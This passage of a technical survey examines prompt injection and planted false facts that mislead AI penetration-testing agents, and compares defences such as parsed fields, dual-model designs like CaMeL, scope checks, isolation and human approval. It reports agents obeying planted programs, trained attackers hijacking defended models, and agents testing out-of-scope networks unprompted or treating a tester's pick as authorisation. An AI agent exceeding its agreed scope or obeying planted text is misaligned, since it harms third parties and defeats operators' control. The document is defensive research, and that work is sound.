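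More recent defences protect small models better against adaptive attacks, but they are far from complete. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model make mistakes in poisoned situations, had a stronger model explain why each was dangerous, and trained the first model on the explanations. This cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 7.59% to 1.26% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 16.97% to 1.05% for a Qwen model of the same size.

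The team then tested the new method on a different benchmark using RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. The attacker's success rate stayed below 20% against the new method but exceeded 60% against Meta SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign training that Shilov and colleagues had also found vulnerable to a trained attacker. The new method is a clear advance, but a rate approaching 20% is still high for an agent that can run shell commands.

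Independent testers also need to separate the effects of the model, the payload and the setting, which all change at once from one system card to the next. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates these variables so that a difference in results has one likely cause. The method also suits recon agents, because the paper's definition of indirect injection covers instructions in tool results and support tickets as well as in documents and web pages.

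### When more training examples help less

Developers often harden a model by running an automated attack tool against it, collecting the injections that work and training the model to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research from November 2026 in which a larger collection of injections produced a weaker agent.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks not used to train either.

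| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks where the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked by the worst unseen attack | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked against the original model on all of them. Both trained copies therefore probably improved on the original, but the copy with more examples improved less.

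This one comparison covers only 40 tasks, so the evidence from it is modest. If the two copies were equally resistant and the results independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The researchers think that once the attack tools found a trick that worked, they tended to reuse it with new wording. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn little about any other. Both tools include checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

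To fix this, the researchers built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still got through on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks and the original completed 61.86%, so the added resistance didn't come from refusing more work.

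A vendor's claim to have tested a recon agent against thousands of injections is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the vendor also reports how many techniques those injections represent. The injections should also vary by channel, because a model exposed only to payloads in web pages may not be prepared for one in a banner.

### Defenders who have given up on injection

Some defenders now expect attacking agents to recognise planted instructions. In 2024, Pasquini and Reworr each helped build a honeypot based on prompt injection. Their November 2026 paper with other researchers, *Say Shibboleth*, describes traps that work without it. The paper cites agents' growing ability to detect and reject injected instructions as one reason for the change.

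The new traps are fake services that require information before releasing something an intruder wants. One offers keys for deploying software, but the visitor must first name its model and write a short record of each change. The request looks like part of the service's normal procedure. The agent supplies the text to get the keys, so there is no conflicting instruction for it to notice.

Differences in wording and organisation then help to identify the model. Across 15 models, the method was right about 90% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Other tests are used to identify the harness, for example by holding a request open to measure how long the harness waits. With four candidate harnesses, these tests were correct in 92% of runs.

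The researchers also told agents running on six models to give a false name. This made the names unreliable, but the agents still disclosed useful evidence through their writing.

This is indirect evidence about resistance to injection, since a change in trap design doesn't measure how often the old design fails. It does show that current agents still respond to requests from a hostile service when those requests fit their task.

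### Why false facts remain a problem

An agent can resist every planted instruction and still skip the panel on port 8443 because it believes a false banner.

Most injection benchmarks wouldn't record a failure when an agent believes the false banner. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task. The false banner contains no task, so an agent that believed it would appear to have resisted.

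Training can have the same gap. In the poisoned examples that Wang and colleagues made for self-reflection training, the correct next action is the one the agent should have taken without the injection:

a*ᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ₊₁

Here a is the action in the clean example and a* is the correct action after the poisoned tool output. The equation holds when the planted text is irrelevant to the user's task, because the agent can ignore it. It fails when the text states a false fact about the target, because the right response to a suspicious banner is often an extra action to check it. A model trained only to ignore irrelevant commands has not been trained to make that check.

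PIPETTE's check has a similar limit. Skipping a service that seems closed and running a program that seems necessary for the test would probably both pass, because both serve the user's request.

The strongest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, planted instructions hijacked it in only 0.5% of attempts in the browser test, yet it ran the planted program in all 30 of its runs in the experiment by Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues. The tests differ in many ways, so the figures don't measure the size of the gap, but they show that a model that resists most injections in one test can still have almost no resistance to a well-designed deception.

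Models can get better at spotting false facts when told what to look for. *Rouxii* compared two versions of the same penetration-testing agent, using three reasoning models on eleven network setups. Both versions had the same tools and received the same kinds of evidence from the targets, but one version's prompt also explained the known signs of three open-source honeypots and gave a rule for classifying them.

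That explanation raised the rate of correct identifications from 19% to 97%. The effect was largest for fake industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%. The signs appeared in the tool output at nearly the same rate for both versions, so the first version had usually received the evidence but didn't identify it as deception.

This is a large improvement, but the prompt supplied much of the answer. Neither a newly designed decoy nor a false sentence in a real server's banner has published signs that a prompt could list. The result supports giving agents specific knowledge about deception, but it doesn't show that a model can work out for itself which claims to doubt.

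Even a low rate of false alarms matters if decoys are rare. The better version mistook the real service for a honeypot in 0.7% of cases. Suppose the same rates applied to a network with 10,000 services, 100 of them decoys. The agent would flag 97 decoys and about 69 real services, so roughly two in five of its warnings would be wrong. If it skipped everything it flagged, it would leave those 69 real services untested.

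### Missing tests on recon agents

No published experiment appears to have measured how recon agents running on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra respond to payloads in banners, certificates or DNS records. Researchers have tested the newest models' ability to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it. The test measured whether the models could find and exploit a route through the network, not whether the network could mislead them.

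Researchers could answer both questions by running each agent on three versions of a similar network: one without deception, one with planted instructions and one with false facts. They could then compare the agents' actions and final reports, but would need to count skipped services as well as harmful commands. The version without deception would show whether an agent's caution made it miss real flaws.

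Tests should include new payloads written for the model under test, with enough runs to detect uncommon failures. If none of 300 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing the same model in several harnesses would show how much protection comes from the model. Runs long enough for the harness to summarise its notes would show whether the agent later accepts as fact a claim it first doubted.

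## Which defences limit the damage?

A recon agent has to read hostile text because it may contain the evidence the agent is looking for. An email assistant can usually drop a suspicious sentence without losing much, but a harness that filters scan results the same way may delete a leaked password, a revealing error message or a developer's note about a forgotten server. It may also delete the false line about port 8443, which an intruder wrote and which may be the client's only sign of a break-in.

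### The conflict between filtering and finding

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues measured this conflict in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026). Most tests of defences record only whether the model obeyed a planted instruction, so a model that used the text as data gets the same score as one that ignored it. Their benchmark separates these outcomes. In one task, the model lists the universities in a document that contains a planted question about which state a certain university is in. If the model obeys, it names the state. If it treats the question as data, it adds the university to its list, and if it ignores the question, it leaves the university out.

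None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences did well on both measures, which were how often the model ignored the planted text and how often it obeyed it. Llama 3.3 70B ignored the text in only 3.5% of cases but obeyed it in 52.2%. With SecAlign training, it obeyed the text in 0.7% of cases and ignored it in 29.0%.

The researchers also planted text in the tool output of 252 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but they ignored the planted text in 46.8%, 27.4% and 32.9% of cases, respectively. A model can therefore score perfectly on resisting injection and still lose evidence.

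Training can reduce the loss. Hermon and colleagues rewarded a small SecAlign model for using planted text as data. On an editing task it hadn't trained on, the share of planted text it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed that text less than 1% of the time. All these tests used fixed attacks, so they don't show how the model would handle adaptive attacks.

How much to filter depends on what each mistake costs. If α is the probability that a passage is unsafe, dropping it is the better choice when:

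α > C_lost / (C_lost + C_hijack)

C_lost is the harm from losing a safe passage, and C_hijack is the harm from keeping one that hijacks the agent. If C_hijack is nine times C_lost, the harness should drop any passage with more than a 10% chance of hijacking the agent. If the two are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Defences that make a hijack less harmful therefore let the agent keep more of what it finds.

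### Parsing output into fixed fields

The harness can reduce a scan result to fixed fields before passing it to any model. For a port scan, the fields might be the port number, state, product and version. The harness drops any text that fits none of them. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, lists parsing tool results among recent defences.

Limiting scan results to set fields, such as version and hostname, stops most planted instructions, but the target still chooses the values. A false version number fits the version field, and a hostname can spell out several words. The harness therefore also has to check each value before using it. In CAI, text inside fake login details ran as a command.

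The main drawback of giving the planning model only parsed fields from tool output is that it misses leads. For example, a comment that mentions an old copy of the site on another port is dropped because no field holds it. Someone also has to write a parser for every tool, while an agent with a shell can run any tool on the machine. One compromise is to save the full output in a file that a tester can search but the planning model can't read.

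Fields can also record how certain a fact is. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), dos Santos describes NeuroSploit, a harness that stores results as a graph of hosts, ports, services and pages. Each entry has a probability and a count of the evidence behind it. NeuroSploit measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Each p is the probability of one possible answer. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy H is 1 when two answers are equally likely and about 0.29 when one of them has a probability of 95%. When entropy is high, NeuroSploit keeps observing because the expected gain from another observation is greater than the expected gain from an attack.

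A graph like this could store the false banner as weak evidence that the panel is out of use. But if the harness gave the banner too much weight, entropy would drop and the agent would stop looking too soon.

### Labelling and filtering text

A harness that keeps free text can label it as untrusted, but the evidence on whether labels work is mixed. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested spotlighting, which puts markers around tool output and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. They ran four models on AgentDojo, 512 times each with the markers and 512 times without.

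The attack success rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% with Llama 3.3, stayed at 7.2% with DeepSeek-V3 and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% with GPT-4o-mini. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as the one for GPT-4o-mini would appear by chance about one time in ten. No attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini in either condition, so its results don't show whether the defence helps.

In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit with GPT-4o, where spotlighting cut the success rate of the strongest indirect attack from 45.1% to 0.3%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 85.0% to 62.5%. With GLM-4.7, that share fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Labels are easy to add, but an operator should test them with the model that will run the agent.

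A filter goes further and blocks or rewrites the text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which a second model receives the user's task and the tool output, then removes anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task. This is hard to judge in reconnaissance, because a payload disguised as a security flaw looks related to the task, as does a sentence about a decommissioned service. The filter also needs an extra model call for each result, and the second model has to read the hostile text.

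Small classifiers need less computing power but can block too much harmless content. Ying and colleagues tested a detector based on DeBERTa, a small text-classification model, which ended the task whenever it detected an injection. Even without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 85% to 40%. Rassul and Rashid tested a similar detector from the same developer. It caught 44.6% of English attacks and flagged 2.1% of harmless English text, but it flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text. An agent that scans sites in many languages would lose much of its evidence to such a filter.

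Flagging a passage does less damage than deleting it. Dos Santos proposes a fast classifier that estimates the probability that a response contains an injection. The two classifiers considered answer in about 0.25 and 0.04 seconds, but dos Santos hasn't tested them against attacks. The harness could then withhold suspicious passages from the planning model and show them to a tester, which would preserve the evidence of an intruder.

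### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A stronger approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that plans the work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. That data goes to a quarantined model, which returns values but can't call tools.

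CaMeL, a design from 2025, adds a program between the two models. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, and the program determines which tools run and in what order. When it needs a fact from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, the steps become:

π = P(g)

vₜ = Q(oₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = π(v₁, …, vₜ)

The privileged model writes a program from the goal, and the quarantined model turns each tool output into a value. The target's text can change those values but not the program.

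CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that replaces a message's recipient. The planned tool call stays the same, but CaMeL can block it because the new address came from an untrusted source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to teams of agents, notes that it was much more secure on AgentDojo than labels or a restricted set of tools. Rassul and Rashid summarise the published results for CaMeL and two other designs, and Ying and colleagues report their own:

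| Design | How it protects the agent | Attack success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans before reading and tracks the source of each value | Close to zero | Task completion falls from 84% to 77% |
| AgentVisor | A checker that never sees raw tool output reviews each call | 0.65% | 1.45% lower task performance; about 1.4 times the running time |
| DRIFT | A secure planner validates each step | 1.3% | Major changes to the agent's code |
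| TaskShield | Checks that the agent is still working on the user's task | 2.07% | Blocks about 30% of legitimate requests |

AgentVisor changes the agent less than CaMeL does. The agent still reads everything, but a separate model reviews its tool calls. The reviewer receives the user's request, the proposed call and a short history without raw tool output. If it rejects the call, it returns a reason and the agent revises the call once. Agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of their tasks with this revision step and 13.3% without it. All the attacks were written by hand, so an attacking model trained against AgentVisor might succeed more often.

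These results come from office and general-purpose tasks, and the defences are harder to apply to reconnaissance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the dual-LLM pattern can't solve a task when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. Reconnaissance is often such a task, because the agent chooses its next tool based on what the last one found. The planner can prepare for common results, for instance by requesting a page from every open web port, but not for a service it doesn't expect.

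The target also keeps some influence over a prepared plan. If the program uses m yes-or-no answers from the quarantined model to choose its next steps, false answers can steer it along up to 2ᵐ routes. The privileged model wrote every route, so the target can't add a new command. But if the program skips any service that the quarantined model labels as decommissioned, one false answer is enough to hide the panel on port 8443.

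Developers may also weaken the separation to make an agent more useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that systems that track data flow often relax their guarantees for this reason, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions. In a recon harness, the likely exception would be letting the planner read an interesting banner in full. No published experiment appears to have tested CaMeL on a recon agent.

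### Checking each call against the agreed scope

Agents sometimes leave the agreed scope without encouragement from a hostile target. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studies how people use language models in penetration tests. In one session, the tester asked the model to check its connection to two authorised internal networks. The model discovered another network, which was out of scope, and tested it without further instruction. A hostile target could exploit this behaviour by mentioning an address.

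If the scope exists only in the prompt, the model decides whether to respect it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) measures this with 30 tasks. The agent can reach each task's goal only by breaking the stated scope, so a careful agent has to leave the task unfinished.

The harness can instead enforce the scope in code. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), dos Santos describes how NeuroSploit does this with a signed permit. The permit lists the allowed hosts, network ranges, web addresses, actions and dates. The design allows an action only if both the permit and the local settings cover it. Nothing the agent reads during the test can widen the permit.

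When dos Santos, who develops NeuroSploit, tested the permits, the harness rejected a forged one, flagged an expired one and removed an unauthorised host from the scope. But when the main target was outside the permit, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the action as allowed. The same version passed all 312 of the project's automated unit tests. The permit check also has to handle redirects, DNS changes during the test and unusual address formats, but dos Santos leaves full testing of these cases to future work.

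A list of allowed addresses can't express every limit. A client might allow an agent to test a login page but forbid it to open customer records. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge each call before it ran. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 calls from agents working on ScopeBench and found that 7.7% broke the scope.

Seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations when given only general rules, because the scope was in the client's request. GLM-5.2 caught 87% of violations when given the request and the agent's earlier calls, and half of its warnings were correct. In 1,000 calls, it would catch about 67 violations, miss 10 and raise 66 false alarms, for $3.22. Claude Opus 4.8, given the request but not the earlier calls, would catch about 73, miss 4 and raise 115 false alarms, for $4.20.

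Reading hostile text improved the judges' accuracy only slightly. Giving GLM-5.2 the full record, including tool output, raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, from 0.64 to 0.66. An operator can therefore withhold tool output from the judge with little loss of accuracy. Caldwell and colleagues didn't test whether a hostile target could manipulate the judge, so these figures may overstate the accuracy of a judge that reads everything.

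### Isolating the machine

If the agent runs a hostile program despite these checks, isolation limits what the program can reach. The harness runs the agent's tools in a container or virtual machine that cannot access the operator's files, and deletes it after the test. A container shares the host machine's operating system core. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that an attacker could escape through a flaw in that core or in the container software. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives stronger separation but uses more memory.

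The operator also has to isolate the network. A hostile program in a container can still attack every machine the container can reach, including internal systems that the agent doesn't need for the test.

Isolation reduces C_hijack in the filtering rule, so the harness can keep more suspicious text. It can let an agent read a suspicious banner in full if the agent runs on a disposable machine with no valuable secrets. If the agent runs on a tester's laptop, the filtering should be stricter, even though the agent will miss some leads.

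### CAI's four layers

After their successful attacks on CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning combined isolation with several filters:

1. Containers separate the agent's commands from the host machine.
2. The command tool looks for signs of injection in web replies before the model reads them, and marks outside content as data.
3. A file check stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
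4. Checks on the model's input and output use fixed patterns, and an AI model analyses the input for subtler attacks.

None of the 140 repeated attempts succeeded. The extra layers added little overhead, delaying the agent by 12.3 milliseconds on average, using 47.2 megabytes of memory and raising processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. The researchers also claim a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but they don't describe a test on harmless pages.

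If p is the chance of success on each independent attempt, the highest rate compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence is:

(1 − p)¹⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.1%

Even this limit may be too low, because the attempts weren't fully independent. A fixed pattern gives the same result each time it is applied to the same payload, so testing each payload ten times may add little information. If each of the 14 payloads counts only once, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 19%.

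Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning already knew all 14 payloads when they tested the defence, so their test did not measure how well it works against an attacker who adapts to the filters. They acknowledge the defence's "inherent fragility" and expect new model abilities to create new ways around it. CAI's guardrail later failed against the planted program in the experiment by Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues.

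### Limiting credentials and outbound connections

PortSwigger advises operators to assume that an attacker can take control of the scanner's reasoning. The scanner's permissions should then limit what the attacker can do. It recommends four principles:

- Give the scanner only the permissions it needs for the current test.
- Use dedicated test accounts with fewer permissions than real administrators have.
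- Enforce access rules in the application or its programming interface, without relying on the model to refuse.
- Treat everything that users can edit as untrusted, including comments and profile fields.

A scanner whose account can't delete users can't carry out a planted instruction to delete them, but it also can't test pages that only administrators see. An operator who needs those pages tested could test them separately on a copy of the site without user-written content. PortSwigger doesn't report how much these principles reduce successful attacks.

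Restricted permissions don't stop an agent from giving its password to the wrong service. Lists of approved sign-in services block too many legitimate ones, and Vervier adds that checking where a redirect came from fails for services that nobody has documented. No wording in the prompt lets the model verify who owns a domain.

Vervier instead recommends that companies use dedicated accounts for penetration tests and change the credentials immediately after each engagement. Companies should also search user-written content for planted references. The agent may still give away its password, but the password opens a less valuable account and stops working once the engagement ends. During a two-week test, a password stolen on the first day could work for up to 13 more days. Changing it daily would cut that to one day at most, though each change may interrupt the agent's session.

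A firewall can allow the agent to connect only to the target, the model provider and a few approved services. This stops a hostile program from sending files to an unrelated server, but it can also block sign-in through an outside service. The agent can still post a secret in a form on the target's own website, so secrets it doesn't need should be kept out of its tool environment, as Strix's developers did with its model key.

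Operators can also use decoys to detect leaks. Rassul and Rashid planted fake credentials in an agent's environment and checked whether they appeared in its outgoing tool calls. They also added fake tools and lists of approved values, such as known bank accounts. Together, these three measures detected 90.7% of the attacks that GPT-4o-mini had followed, with no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs.

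The fake credentials never triggered an alarm in the standard tests because the agents didn't browse files, though recon agents often do. Approved values are harder to use with a shell because the agent can put almost anything in a command. An attack that uses only approved tools and values also goes undetected.

### Asking a person

A harness can ask a person to approve risky actions, but people stop reading the requests if there are too many. Caldwell and colleagues cite evidence that users soon approve requests without understanding them. The agents in their dataset averaged 49 calls per run. If every warning went to a person, GLM-5.2 would produce six or seven requests per run and Claude Opus 4.8 about nine, and at least half would be false alarms.

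The way an agent asks for approval can also mislead the person giving it. In another session from *Beyond Automation*, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible direction for the attack. The tester selected it, and the model treated the choice as authorisation. It later recognised that the network was outside the original scope but continued because of the earlier approval. An approval request should therefore show the relevant part of the scope and the source of the suggestion.

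Vervier objects that human confirmation defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. How much it limits autonomy depends on how often the harness requires it. Confirming every command would make the agent almost useless, but interruptions should be less frequent if the harness requires confirmation only before the agent first enters a password on an unfamiliar domain. The tester still needs a way to verify the domain, such as contacting the client.

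### The false banner

The line about the panel on port 8443 shows what most of these defences leave open. Suppose a harness uses one defence at a time:

| Defence | Effect on the false claim |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Remove the claim if the parser keeps only the product and version |
| Labels | Warn the model about instructions, but the claim contains none |
| Filters | Probably keep the claim; deleting it would also hide a sign of the intruder |
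| Separate reader and planner | Prevent new commands, but the reader may still report the panel as decommissioned |
| Scope check | Allows a request to the panel but doesn't require one |
| Isolation | No effect |
| Limited credentials and connections | No effect |
| Human approval | No effect unless the harness asks before the agent skips a service |

Isolation limits the damage that commands can do, so it doesn't protect against the banner, which contains no command. An agent in a sealed machine can still skip the panel and report that it found nothing wrong. *ATOBench* started each run with a fresh agent and workspace and a newly built copy of the target, but this did nothing to correct the false replies that cut proven SQL injection findings from 44% to zero.

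In one of the benchmark's milder deceptions, the target's first login reply hid a piece of evidence that later logins revealed. The agents obtained the evidence in 45 of 75 runs and reported it correctly in 44 of those 45. Their main difficulty was obtaining accurate evidence, so a defence against false facts has to make the agent check again, preferably in a different way.

NeuroSploit requires the agent to cite recorded evidence for each finding, and a program outside the model checks whether that evidence is sufficient. This blocks findings that the model invented or copied from a hostile page without proof. But a hostile server writes the replies that the program checks, so a careful attacker may be able to fake the evidence.

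Requiring evidence for each finding also makes the harness miss real flaws. In a test by dos Santos on a practice website known to contain SQL injection, NeuroSploit scheduled 245 specialised agents but confirmed no findings, because none of the agents produced the required evidence.

A rule about findings can't catch the skipped panel, because the agent reports no finding for the program to check. The harness could catch the omission by comparing two lists:

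untested ports = open ports − ports the agent tested

The first list comes from the port scan and the second from the log of tool calls. Neither depends on the agent's notes, so the false note can't remove port 8443 from the result. The harness could then require the agent to request the panel before finishing the report.

This check takes little effort in a small test, but a large network may have thousands of open ports. The intruder could also make the server answer that request with a false notice that the panel has closed. The tester would then have to ask the client, who should know whether the panel is still in use.
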